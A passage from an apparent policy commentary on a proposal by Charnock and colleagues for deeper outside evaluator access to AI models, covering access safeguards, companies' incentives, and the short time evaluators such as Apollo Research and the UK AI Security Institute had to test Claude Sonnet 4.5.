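For the more sensitive stages, Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that shut down automatically, supervised reading rooms and logs of every file an evaluator opens. Part of their evidence that the benefits might outweigh the drawbacks is that companies often volunteer for outside assessments. But companies have mostly volunteered for limited access, which does not show that deeper access would be worthwhile for them.

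Time may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They also describe longer assessments of more than 20 working days. An evaluator with five days has little time to repeat a test, check the grader and read hundreds of transcripts. A laboratory could reduce the delay by agreeing on the protocol, preparing the tasks and checking the grader on an older model before the new one is ready, but evaluators would still need the final version to run the tests and read the transcripts.
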